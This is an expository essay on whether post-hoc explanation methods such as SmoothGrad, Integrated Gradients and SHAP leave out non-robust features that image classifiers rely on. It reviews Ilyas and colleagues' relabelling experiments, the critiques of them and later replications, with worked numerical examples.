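# Can post-hoc explanation methods hide features that a classifier uses?

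## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful?

A post-hoc explanation is an account of why a trained machine-learning model gave a particular output. A separate method produces it after training, without changing the model. For a model that sorts photographs into categories, the explanation is usually a heat map over the photograph, bright where the method scores the pixels as important. For a model that reads text, it may be a set of highlighted words. Engineers use such explanations to look for faults in models, and *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) suggests that a doctor could use one to see which part of a scan led to a diagnosis.

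These uses depend on the explanation being right about the model. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that image classifiers rely partly on patterns that make no sense to people, and that methods built to give readable explanations hide those patterns. Judging this claim first requires a definition of what makes an explanation right about a model.

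### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input and returns a class. A photograph, for example, is input as a list of numbers, one for each pixel in each colour channel. A neural network passes these numbers through layers of simple units, and a unit's value for a given input is called its activation. The last layer has one unit for each class, and the values of these units are the class scores, or logits. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by raising the constant e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of the results. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

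*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) examines a network trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, which outputs 1,000 logits for each photograph. The paper visualises logits rather than probabilities because the probability of "dog" can rise when only the logit for "cat" has fallen.

Most explanation methods for such networks start from the input gradient, the rate at which an output changes as each input value changes slightly. If the gradient of the "dog" logit at some pixel is 3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.03. Back-propagation, which is also used in training to adjust a network's weights, computes the gradient for every pixel in a single pass.

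Gradients also make it easy to fool a classifier. An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make the classifier give a wrong answer. To make theirs, Ilyas and colleagues searched the images within a small distance of the original photograph for the one that a classifier most strongly assigns to a chosen wrong class. Such images show that a classifier's output can depend on differences people do not see.

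### How the main methods work

The simplest method is the plain gradient map. Simonyan and colleagues motivate it with a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results, so the weights fully explain its output. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given photograph, and the weights of that function are the input gradient. For each pixel, the map shows the largest gradient magnitude across the colour channels.

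A gradient describes only very small changes, which causes trouble once an output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The function climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from there on. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only thing the output depends on. Their own method, Integrated Gradients, picks a neutral baseline input x′ (for photographs, a black image), moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, and adds up the gradients on the way:

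IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so x gets a score of 2 × ½ = 1. This equals the difference between the outputs at the baseline and at the input. The scores always sum to this difference, a property called completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that only their method satisfies a short list of axioms. Counterexamples to those uniqueness claims have since appeared, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) uniquely identifies the method using four new sets of axioms.

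Gradient maps of photographs tend to look speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that this happens because the gradient fluctuates sharply with tiny changes to the photograph. Their method adds random noise to many copies of the photograph, computes a gradient map for each, and averages the maps. They judged by eye that noise of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values worked best, and that the averaged map hardly changed beyond about 50 copies.

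*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) works further inside the network. A convolutional layer produces a stack of activation maps, small grids that record how strongly a learned pattern occurs at each place in the image. Grad-CAM takes the maps from the last such layer and weights each one by the average gradient of the class's logit over that map. It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative values to zero, so only evidence for the class remains. For VGG, a widely used image network, the result is a coarse 14 × 14 grid that can be stretched over the photograph.

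*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which is based on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output, which is the expected output when nothing about the input is known. It then reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The credit depends on the order in which the features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all orders. Computing the expected output when some features are unknown requires an assumption about how the features are related, and a common simplification is to treat them as independent.

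Feature visualisation produces a picture of what a network responds to as, say, a dog, rather than explaining its output for a particular input. Simonyan and colleagues start from a blank image and adjust its pixels step by step to raise the logit of one class, minus a penalty for large pixel values. Earlier researchers had applied the same procedure to units in the hidden layers. The penalty is a simple example of an explanation prior, a preference for a certain kind of result that the method imposes regardless of what the network computes.

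### Convincing people and describing the model

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the reasoning behind the model's output. Researchers had often confused the two. Because "reasoning" is hard to define in a network, it is more useful to define a faithful explanation narrowly, as one that reports what the model's output depends on.

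An explanation can help users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they trust the right answers more and do better at their task, even though the highlights are unrelated to how the model reached its answer. Better task performance is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. Users' approval isn't either, because anyone who could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model. The worst case Jacovi and Goldberg describe is a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. Galinkin (2022), in *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods*, cites user studies in which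 people tended to believe an algorithm that came with explanations, even when the explanations were wrong or entirely random.

The evaluation of SmoothGrad shows how plausibility and faithfulness get mixed up in practice. Smilkov and colleagues had no known right answer to test against, so they inspected 200 photographs and asked, among other things, whether the highlights fell on the object and stayed off the background. This tests plausibility rather than faithfulness, because a perfectly faithful map would fail if the network relied on the background. They acknowledge that the speckle in raw gradient maps may be accurate, and that pixels scattered across the image may be central to the network's decision.

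Jacovi and Goldberg want measures that let users judge how faithful an explanation method is for a given model and range of inputs. They don't require perfect faithfulness, because an explanation is simpler than the model and so loses something, and anyone who searches long enough will find an input on which it misleads.

### Present, predictive, represented, used

"What the output depends on" needs some care too. For Ilyas and colleagues a feature is any function that turns an input into a number. The brightness of one pixel is a feature, and so is how furry an animal looks, and so is a pattern of tiny differences across the whole image for which nobody has a word. Four things can be true of a feature:

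- It is present in the data if it varies from one input to another.
- It is predictive, or useful, if it correlates with the correct label.
- It is represented if the network's activations carry it, so that someone could read it off from them.
- It is used if changing it, with everything else held fixed, changes the model's output.

People easily confuse one of these with the next. A watermark on one photograph in ten is present, but it predicts nothing if it is equally common in every class. A network may never learn to detect a predictive pattern, or may represent a feature without using it. The simplified classifier that Ilyas and colleagues analyse multiplies each learned feature by a weight and outputs the sign of the sum, so a feature with a weight of zero is present in the activations but does not affect the output. A model may also use a feature that predicts nothing outside its training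 data.

Suppose that a model computes the score 2a + 0b from two input features and answers "yes" when the score is positive. Let a and b each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9 between them, and let the correct answer be "yes" exactly when a is positive. Someone who saw only b and answered "yes" when it was positive would be right about 86% of the time. Ilyas and colleagues measure a feature's usefulness as the average product of the feature and the label (+1 or −1), which gives 0.80 for a and 0.72 for b. But the model does not use b, since changing b never changes the score. An explanation that highlights b is therefore unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to an expert who knows that b predicts the correct answer.

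Attribution methods differ even on a model this small. Take an input with a = b = 1, where the score is 2. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero, and SHAP with the assumption of independence all give 2 to a and 0 to b. SHAP as Lundberg and Lee define it, with expected outputs that take account of the correlation, gives 1.1 to a and 0.9 to b. When b comes first in the order, the expected score rises from 0 to 1.8 because a high b makes a high a likely, and SHAP credits b with that increase. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of such methods, notes that the two ways of handling unknown features agree only when the features are independent. The 0.9 correctly measures how much an observer can learn about the score from b, but it is wrong as a report of what the score depends on.

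### Deletion tests

The formula shows that b has a weight of zero. Researchers can't read an input's influence directly from a network with millions of weights, so they change the inputs instead. A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how much the output changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) had already used a similar method in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering parts of photographs to find out which ones mattered to a classifier.

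*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines two scores for the test. Let m(x) be the probability the model gives its predicted class on the full input x, and let r be the part of x that the explanation highlights.

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing r makes the model much less confident. Low sufficiency is also good, despite the name, because it means the model is nearly as confident with r alone as with the full input. When an explanation scores every word, DeYoung and colleagues remove the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words in turn and average the results.

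In the example, suppose the probability of "yes" is the softmax of the score against a fixed 0, which gives 0.88, and we delete a feature by setting it to its mean. An explanation that names a gets a comprehensiveness of 0.38 and a sufficiency of 0, while one that names b gets 0 and 0.38. The test finds the right explanation without anyone looking at the weights. It works less well on real inputs, partly because, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out, a picture with altered pixels may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

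On real text, these scores can disagree with human judgment. In the *ERASER* datasets, people had marked the passages that support each correct answer. DeYoung and colleagues compared those marks with several ways of scoring the words for the same model. Two of them were attention weights, which the network itself computes to decide how much each word contributes, and LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text. On film reviews, attention agreed best with the human marks, at 0.42 on a measure where random scores got 0.26, while LIME barely beat chance at 0.28. But LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, with 0.19 against 0.13 for attention and 0.06 for random scores. This is only one of seven datasets, and on two of the others LIME also agreed best with people. LIME also has some advantage on comprehensiveness, because it learns from altered texts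 and comprehensiveness is measured by deleting words. Still, choosing between the two methods by their agreement with people on film reviews would have meant choosing the one whose highest-scored words had less influence on the model's output.

Both scores are still used. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) applied them to SHAP explanations of a model that classifies judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. When they added a training term meant to reduce bias, the model classified as well as before, but the sufficiency of the explanations got worse in all five training runs.

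### Highlighting too much and leaving things out

An explanation can go wrong by omitting a feature that the model uses or by highlighting one that it does not use. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote a requirement against each error. First, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and the outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero score. Second, a variable must get a score of zero if the function does not depend on it. The plain gradient breaks the first requirement at x = 2 in their levelled-off example. SHAP breaks the second when a and b are correlated and it credits b in 2a + 0b.

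A method can meet both requirements and still omit a feature that the function uses. Take the function min(x₁, x₂), the smaller of two numbers, with a baseline of zeros and an input of x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁ and none to x₂, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from the baseline to the input. Shapley averaging gives each of them half. Yet the function does use x₂, since lowering it from 3 to 0.5 would halve the output. Sundararajan and colleagues, who give this example, call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. Such disagreement is common. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

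Omission is the main concern below because it is what Ilyas and colleagues allege. It is also the harder error to notice, since a missing feature leaves no mark on the map, while a bright patch on empty sky looks suspicious. A heat map can even omit a feature while highlighting the right place, because it scores pixels and a feature may be a pattern across many of them. A bright patch over a dog's ear is equally consistent with a classifier that responds to the ear's shape and one that responds to a texture there too faint for people to see. Galinkin raises the same problem for medical scans, where a highlighted region does not show a doctor what in that region the model used. The doctor will most likely assume it was whatever a doctor would have looked at.

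## Do classifiers rely on patterns that people cannot see?

A heat map that leaves out a faint texture is unfaithful only if the classifier uses that texture. Ilyas and colleagues therefore had to show that ordinary classifiers use patterns people cannot see before they could accuse explanation methods of hiding anything. Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which they trained classifiers on photographs whose labels looked wrong to people. These classifiers then recognised normal photographs far more often than chance. Critics published objections the same year, and other researchers have since repeated the experiment, some with much lower scores. The finding has held up, but it does not show how much any one decision depends on such patterns.

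### Useful and fragile features

Take a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. Ilyas and colleagues rescale all features to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 so that they can compare them. A feature f is useful, as before, if it correlates with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0

Here E means the average over the data. A feature is robustly useful if it still correlates with the label after an adversary has made the most damaging small change δ to every input:

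E[min y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0

The minimum is over a set Δ of permitted changes, such as those that move no pixel value by more than a fixed amount. A useful but non-robust feature, or fragile feature for short, meets the first condition, but its worst-case average is below zero. On average, it points to the right class on ordinary inputs and to the wrong class on inputs the adversary has altered.

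These definitions involve human vision only through the choice of Δ. If Δ contains only changes too small for people to notice, and one of them reverses a feature, then people were not judging the picture by that feature.

Ordinary training does not penalise fragile features. In the simplest version that Ilyas and colleagues analyse, training raises the average of the label y times the weighted sum of the features, so a feature's usefulness depends only on its correlation with the label. A visible tail, for example, has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that nobody could name.

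### An example with two inputs

Suppose that a classifier predicts a class y, which is either 1 or −1, from two inputs that are normally distributed within each class. The first, x₁, has mean y and standard deviation 1, and represents something easy to see. The second, x₂, has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 0.05, and represents a faint pattern. The signal in x₂ is ten times weaker, but its noise is twenty times smaller, so x₂ predicts the class better. The sign of x₁ alone gives the right class 84.1% of the time, compared with 97.7% for the sign of x₂.

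If the noise in the two inputs is independent, the best linear classifier weights each input by its mean divided by its variance. The weights are 1/1² = 1 for x₁ and 0.1/0.05² = 40 for x₂. The score x₁ + 40x₂ has the right sign 98.7% of the time.

Suppose an adversary now shifts each input by 0.2 against the label. When y = +1, the mean of x₁ falls from 1 to 0.8 and the mean of x₂ falls from 0.1 to −0.1. The average score drops from 5 to −3.2, and accuracy drops to about 8%. A classifier that used only x₁ would still be right 78.8% of the time.

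Under these definitions, x₁ is robust, while x₂ is useful but not robust. Goh (2019) showed in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* that, for any feature that is a weighted sum of inputs, the worst-case correlation equals the ordinary correlation minus a penalty proportional to the permitted change. Here x₁ has a usefulness of 0.71 and a penalty of 0.14, which leaves 0.57. The usefulness of x₂ is 0.89, but its penalty is twice that, which leaves −0.89.

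The same shift of 0.2 is a fifth of a standard deviation for x₁ and four standard deviations for x₂. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, for two bell-curve classes like these, the classifier's vulnerability comes from the mismatch between the size of a shift as the adversary measures it and its size relative to the spread of the data. For a given total variance, the classifier is least vulnerable when the data vary equally in every direction.

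### Training on labels that look wrong

The example contains a fragile feature by construction. To find out whether photographs contain any, Ilyas and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and Restricted ImageNet, for which they merged classes of the larger ImageNet collection into nine groups such as dogs, birds and insects. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a standard classifier on the original photographs.
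2. Pick a target class for each training photograph. In one version the target is random. In the other, every class has a fixed target, such as the next class on the list.
3. Alter each photograph slightly, following the classifier's gradient, so that the classifier assigns it to the target class.
4. Replace the correct label with the target class.
5. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered photographs with their new labels, and test it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

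On CIFAR-10 the alteration could move a photograph by a distance of at most 0.5, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over the 3,072 numbers in a photograph, that comes to a little over two of the 256 brightness levels. A person looking at the fixed-target set would see ordinary photographs with consistently wrong labels. The new classifiers scored as follows on the unaltered test photographs:

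| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would score 10%. In Restricted ImageNet, dogs account for 118 of the 203 original classes in the nine groups, so always answering "dog" would score about 58% if the test photographs follow those proportions. But a classifier would not learn to do this from either altered set, because random targets make all labels equally common, and with fixed targets the most common label belongs to a much smaller group.

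The patterns that the new classifiers learned must also occur in normal photographs and go with the correct class there, because they helped the classifiers on the test. The first classifier responds to the same patterns, since the alterations came from its gradient. Ilyas and colleagues also tested the new classifiers on CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of test photographs for the same ten classes, in case years of research had tuned methods to the old ones. Classifiers trained with random targets scored 55%, and those trained with fixed targets scored 44%.

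As a control, they made the alterations with a robust model, whose outputs withstand small worst-case changes to the input. The new classifier trained on the fixed-target version of this set scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. It had learned the wrong names for what people see in the photographs, as a person trained on the same labels would have. So tiny alterations produce the effect only when they come from a classifier that responds to fragile patterns.

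### Why fixed targets are the stronger evidence

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper, with replies. One of them, *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019), questioned the random-target result. An alteration too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly towards the target class, and the new classifier might learn from that shift.

In the two-input example, suppose we shift both inputs by 0.2 towards a random target t. The input x₁ had no connection with t before the shift, but afterwards it averages 0.2t. A new classifier trained only on x₁ would learn even from this weak correlation that high values mean +1. That rule is also correct for the original data, so the classifier would score the full 84.1% there without using the fragile input.

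Fixed targets rule this out. With two classes, every input with y = +1 is now labelled −1, but its x₁ still averages 0.8. A classifier trained on x₁ alone would learn the rule backwards and score 15.9% on the original data. A classifier trained on both inputs would give x₁ a weight of −0.8 and x₂ a weight of 40, and would score 93% on the original data, entirely because of x₂.

Goh measured the leak on CIFAR-10 by training a linear classifier on only ten provably robust features and testing it on normal photographs. It scored 23.5% after training on the random-target set and 6.81%, which is below chance, after training on the fixed-target set. He compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that total is the Restricted ImageNet score. The CIFAR-10 total is 63.3%, so leakage could explain more of the random-target result than his comparison suggests, and more complex robust features might leak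 more. For fixed targets, he correctly quotes the CIFAR-10 total of 44%, and he found no leakage. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed that the concern was valid and said it was one reason they had built the fixed-target set.

In the fixed-target set, the visible object and the fragile pattern both predict the training label, so a new classifier can learn from either. Classifiers that follow the fragile pattern score well on the correct labels of the test photographs, while those that follow the object score well on the shifted labels. Ilyas and colleagues found 43.7% accuracy on the correct labels and 16.2% on the shifted labels, so the fragile patterns had more influence than the visible objects.

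Fragile patterns do not always influence a classifier more than visible objects do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, ran the same test on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network and larger alterations. When he limited the total distance, the scores were 33.2% on correct labels and 27.3% on shifted ones. When he instead limited the change to each pixel value, they were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible objects had more influence. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, got 21.9% on correct labels with fixed targets and 46.8% with random ones. All these scores are well above the 10% expected by chance, so the basic effect is repeatable, but its size depends heavily on the set-up. The claim that classifiers can learn from fragile patterns is better supported than the claim that they rely on them more than on visible ones.

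### Fooling a classifier without useful features

Nakkiran mainly argued that a tiny change can fool a classifier without containing anything useful. He trained eleven classifiers of the same design from different random starting weights, then searched for alterations that pushed one of them to the target class while the other ten still gave the correct answer. With a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value, these alterations fooled the attacked classifier 98.6% of the time but made a newly trained one give the target class only 0.8% of the time. For ordinary adversarial examples, the figures were 99.6% and 52.1%.

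When he repeated the fixed-target experiment with his own alterations, the new classifier scored 2.5% on the correct labels and 75.9% on the shifted ones, because it had learned only from the visible objects.

He also built a task in which no fragile feature exists. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 to every pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained on 10,000 such images until it fitted even the wrong labels could be fooled by changes of 0.01.

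Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to show only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. Fooling a classifier with a tiny change therefore does not by itself reveal a useful pattern. They also took Nakkiran's result as support for a related finding in the original paper. Ilyas and colleagues had trained five network designs on the fixed-target set made with one network. The designs that scored best on normal photographs were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples. One would expect this if different classifiers pick up the same fragile patterns from the data. Nakkiran's alterations fit the same trend, since they fool almost no other classifier and a new classifier learns almost nothing from them.

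*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) reproduced both relabelling results, then tried to determine whether the alteration to each photograph changed a shared feature or exploited a quirk of one classifier. The researchers trained four more copies of the attacked classifier and compared the copies' average output before and after each alteration. They counted the feature as shared if the output changed about as much as it differs between unaltered photographs of the two classes, and counted the alteration as exploiting a quirk if the output hardly changed. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the weakest successful alterations exploited quirks, while most of the stronger ones changed shared features.

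The quirks were also easier to disturb. After small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes, the attacked classifier still gave the target class for 95% of ordinary adversarial photographs, but it returned to the correct class for 86% of the photographs altered to avoid fooling the copies. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that adversarial examples can also arise because a layer stores more features than it has dimensions.

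### Copying, and a loose definition

Eric Wallace, another contributor to the *Distill* exchange, suggested that the new classifier copies the first one, which assigns the new labels to the altered images. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment also works when the new classifier has a different design, so it cannot be copying weights. If it copies the features that the first classifier uses, that is what they claim happens. Nakkiran's set strengthens their case, because the first classifier assigns the new labels there too, yet a new classifier trained on that set does not learn to classify normal photographs as the first one does.

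Nakkiran also called the definition of a fragile feature vacuous, because under it every dataset contains fragile features, and for every robust feature there is a fragile one that gives the same values on all the data. Goh showed one way this can happen when he looked for fragile features that separate trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. He found none among the basic directions in which the photographs vary, where the finest patterns were both less useful and less robust. He could build one by adding up many weak, fragile directions, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind, but also by mixing a useful robust feature with a useless fragile one.

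Adding a third input x₃ to the example, pure noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05, shows the problem with the mixture. The feature x₁ + 20x₃ has a usefulness of 0.58, all of it due to x₁. Shifting x₁ and x₃ by 0.2 against the label makes the feature's correlation with the label negative, so the feature counts as useful and fragile even though its fragile part, x₃, does not predict the label.

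Engstrom and colleagues agreed that the definition is flawed, but pointed out that the fixed-target experiment does not have this flaw. If x₁ and x₃ were the only inputs, training on the altered data would make the new classifier rely on x₃, which is noise in the original data, and reverse the relationship between x₁ and the class. It would score 42%, worse than guessing between two classes. The real classifiers did much better than guessing, so mixtures of this kind can't explain the results.

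### Removing fragile features from the data

In an opposite experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the fragile features from CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they adjusted the pixels of an unrelated photograph until a robust model's last hidden layer gave nearly the same activations as for the original. They gave the resulting image the original's label. Features that the robust model does not use come from the unrelated photograph, so they should have no connection with the label.

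A standard classifier trained on this "robustified" set scored 85.4% on normal photographs and 48.2% when an adversary could move each photograph by a distance of 0.25. A standard classifier trained on the original photographs scored 95.3% and 4.5% on the same two tests. The training procedure was the same, so the difference comes from the data, as one would expect if classifiers learn fragile patterns because the photographs contain them.

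Later tests have weakened this evidence. When the adversary could move photographs by 0.5, Ilyas and colleagues still measured 21.9% accuracy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, rebuilt the set, applied a stronger attack and got 18.9%. Their figure fell to 8.2% without the random flips and crops usually used in training. Crawford and colleagues allowed changes of 8/255 to every pixel value, up to three and a half times the distance. Their classifier trained on robustified photographs kept only 2.0% accuracy, against 61.6% for a classifier trained directly to resist attacks. Their comparison with extra copies also indicated that robustified photographs still contain fragile features, so the procedure removes only some of them.

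### Do the patterns help other kinds of training?

Li and colleagues raised a more basic doubt, that fragile patterns may not be real features. A real feature should help in more than one kind of training, just as knowing what a dog looks like helps with many tasks. Besides ordinary training on labels, they tried three methods that learn from images without labels. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise two altered versions of the same image as a pair. Masked image modelling teaches it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion models learn to remove noise.

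Li and colleagues used the matching procedure just described with a robust model to make a training set with robust features, and with a standard model to make one with fragile features. After each of the four kinds of training, they fitted a simple linear classifier to the network's activations, measured its accuracy on normal photographs, and divided this by the accuracy they got from training on the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for fragile ones. Training on labels alone gave 0.854 for robust features and 0.823 for fragile ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the lowest ratios were 0.672 for robust features and 0.134 for fragile ones. They concluded that fragile features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

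This result bears on what the patterns mean, but it does not show that a classifier trained on labels ignores them. Whether a model uses a feature depends on that model, and a shortcut that helps no other kind of training can still decide its output. The 0.823 figure supports Ilyas and colleagues, since it shows that networks trained on labels learn a great deal from the fragile patterns. Li and colleagues also took fragile patterns from networks trained without labels. Patterns from contrastive learning gave 60% accuracy when used for contrastive learning again, and 19% when used for training on labels. Networks trained in different ways may therefore have different fragile patterns, so an explanation could miss different patterns in each.

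### Small parts of visible things

Springer and colleagues asked what the fragile patterns might be. The patterns could be accidents of a dataset, unrelated to the object, or small parts of things that people do see, such as the texture of a dog's nose, which is meaningless to people when seen on its own.

Springer and colleagues tested whether fragile and robust features are connected. They trained classifiers on fixed-target sets, where only fragile features lead to the correct class, and tested them on robustified photographs, where only robust features should. If the two kinds of feature were unconnected, the classifiers should have scored below chance, because they had learned to link visible objects with the wrong labels. They scored 11 to 14% on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, and 22 to 24% on a small-image version of the nine ImageNet groups, where the researchers put chance at 11%.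 The researchers concluded that the two kinds are entangled, meaning that many fragile features respond to pieces of the same patterns as robust ones.

The margin on CIFAR-10 is small. The test also assumes that robustified photographs contain no useful fragile features. Crawford and colleagues have since disputed this, and any that remained would raise the scores even without entanglement. Still, the idea is a useful warning that some fragile features may lie exactly where people look, rather than being spread over the background like static.

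### Fine detail and medical images

Engstrom and colleagues discuss evidence that does not involve adversarial examples. Models learned to classify using only the high-frequency part of photographs, which contains the finest detail but not the broader shapes and shading. These filtered photographs look plain grey to people, yet the models chose the correct class out of ImageNet's 1,000 about half the time. No other classifier had altered the photographs, so neither leakage nor copying can explain the result. Natural photographs therefore contain predictive detail that people overlook, though a classifier trained on whole photographs might make little use of it.

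In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the random-target experiment on five sets of 32-pixel-wide medical images. They averaged accuracy over the classes so that common diagnoses would not dominate. New classifiers trained on the altered and relabelled images scored 59.2% on tissue slides, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on chest X-rays for pneumonia, where guessing gives 50%. Scores on the other three sets were also well above chance. The researchers did not try fixed targets, so an unknown part of these scores may come from leakage.

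### How much of a decision depends on them?

Evidence that a classifier responds to a pattern does not show how much the classifier relies on it. In the two-input example, a typical case with y = +1 has x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.1, so its score is 1 + 4 = 5. The fragile input, x₂, supplies 80% of that score. But the classifier is 40 times as sensitive to x₂ as to x₁, since shifting x₂ by 0.2 changes the score by 8, while shifting x₁ by the same amount changes it by 0.2.

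The gap can be much wider. Suppose another input also has a weight of 40 but stays within 0.001 of zero in the data. An adversary who shifts this input by 0.2 changes the score by 8, just as with x₂, but the input contributes at most 0.04 to the score on unaltered data. Engstrom and colleagues similarly distinguish a classifier that is oversensitive in a direction with no useful information from one that relies on a useful feature. The fixed-target experiment can separate these two cases, because a new classifier would learn nothing useful from the added input.

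However, the experiment cannot measure how much the original classifier relies on fragile patterns. The 43.7% on CIFAR-10 is the accuracy of a new classifier, trained on photographs in which the fragile patterns were stronger than usual and the visible objects pointed to the wrong class. In the two-input example, the new classifier's accuracy rises from 93% to 97% when the adversary's shift increases from 0.2 to 0.5, even though the original classifier is unchanged and x₂ still supplies 80% of its typical score.

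Another approach is to discourage fragile features during training and measure how much accuracy falls. Mouton and colleagues penalised classifiers whose outputs changed under small worst-case alterations. Accuracy fell by 2 to 12 percentage points depending on the dataset, and from 88.6% to 76.1% on tissue slides. This loss measures how much accuracy the fragile features add beyond what the visible ones provide, so the classifier may rely on fragile features much more than the loss suggests. Without x₂, the classifier in the example loses only 14.6 points of accuracy, although x₂ supplied most of its score.

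Mouton and colleagues also tested the standard classifiers on images with blur, noise, changed contrast and similar damage. On tissue slides, their accuracy fell from 88.6% to 24.9%, while classifiers trained to avoid fragile features scored 45.8% on the damaged slides. On damaged retinal scans, the standard classifiers scored 27.7% and the others 60.9%. Mouton and colleagues attribute the difference to fragile features, and it suggests that the standard classifiers depended on them for many of their correct answers. But blur and noise damage visible features too, and the classifiers were not trained on such images, so we can't tell from the drops in accuracy what share of any one diagnosis rested on patterns that a doctor could not see.

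## Do methods that clean up explanations remove such patterns?

Ordinary classifiers use some patterns that people cannot see, though nobody can say how much a given decision depends on them. An explanation method that removes these patterns is unfaithful to that extent. A short calculation shows that SmoothGrad can remove them, and penalties on fine detail can too. It is harder to find out how often this happens with real classifiers, because fine detail in a gradient map can come from a pattern the classifier has learned or from the way its layers pass signals on, and the usual scores for explanations do a poor job of distinguishing the two.

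### The argument

Ilyas and colleagues make the accusation in a few sentences. Spelled out, it has four premises:

1. Standard classifiers rely on fragile patterns, because these patterns predict the label.
2. People cannot make sense of these patterns.
3. A faithful explanation has to report them, because the output depends on them.
4. Methods with an explanation prior favour results that make sense to people, so they suppress patterns that don't.

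It follows that these methods "actually hide features" that the classifier uses. Ilyas and colleagues add that explanations cannot be both readable and faithful without also changing how the model is trained. They present this as an implication of their hypothesis that classifiers rely on fragile patterns, and they name three methods as examples without explaining how each works.

The fourth premise needs to be checked separately for each method, because a prior penalises something specific, such as sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. A fragile pattern does not necessarily have the property that the prior penalises.

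The conclusion also has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that some cleaned-up explanations omit features that the classifier uses, which a single example is enough to prove. The strong reading is that no explanation of a standard classifier can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the classifier. The end of the paper is closer to the strong reading, since it rules out having both as long as models rely on fragile features.

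The strong reading also assumes that an explanation is unfaithful if it omits any feature the classifier uses, whereas Jacovi and Goldberg treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. It assumes, too, that fragile patterns stay meaningless to people however someone presents them. The experiments show only that people don't notice the patterns in a photograph at their natural strength. A researcher might still magnify a pattern, describe it statistically, or discover that it is part of the texture of something visible, as Springer and colleagues suspect.

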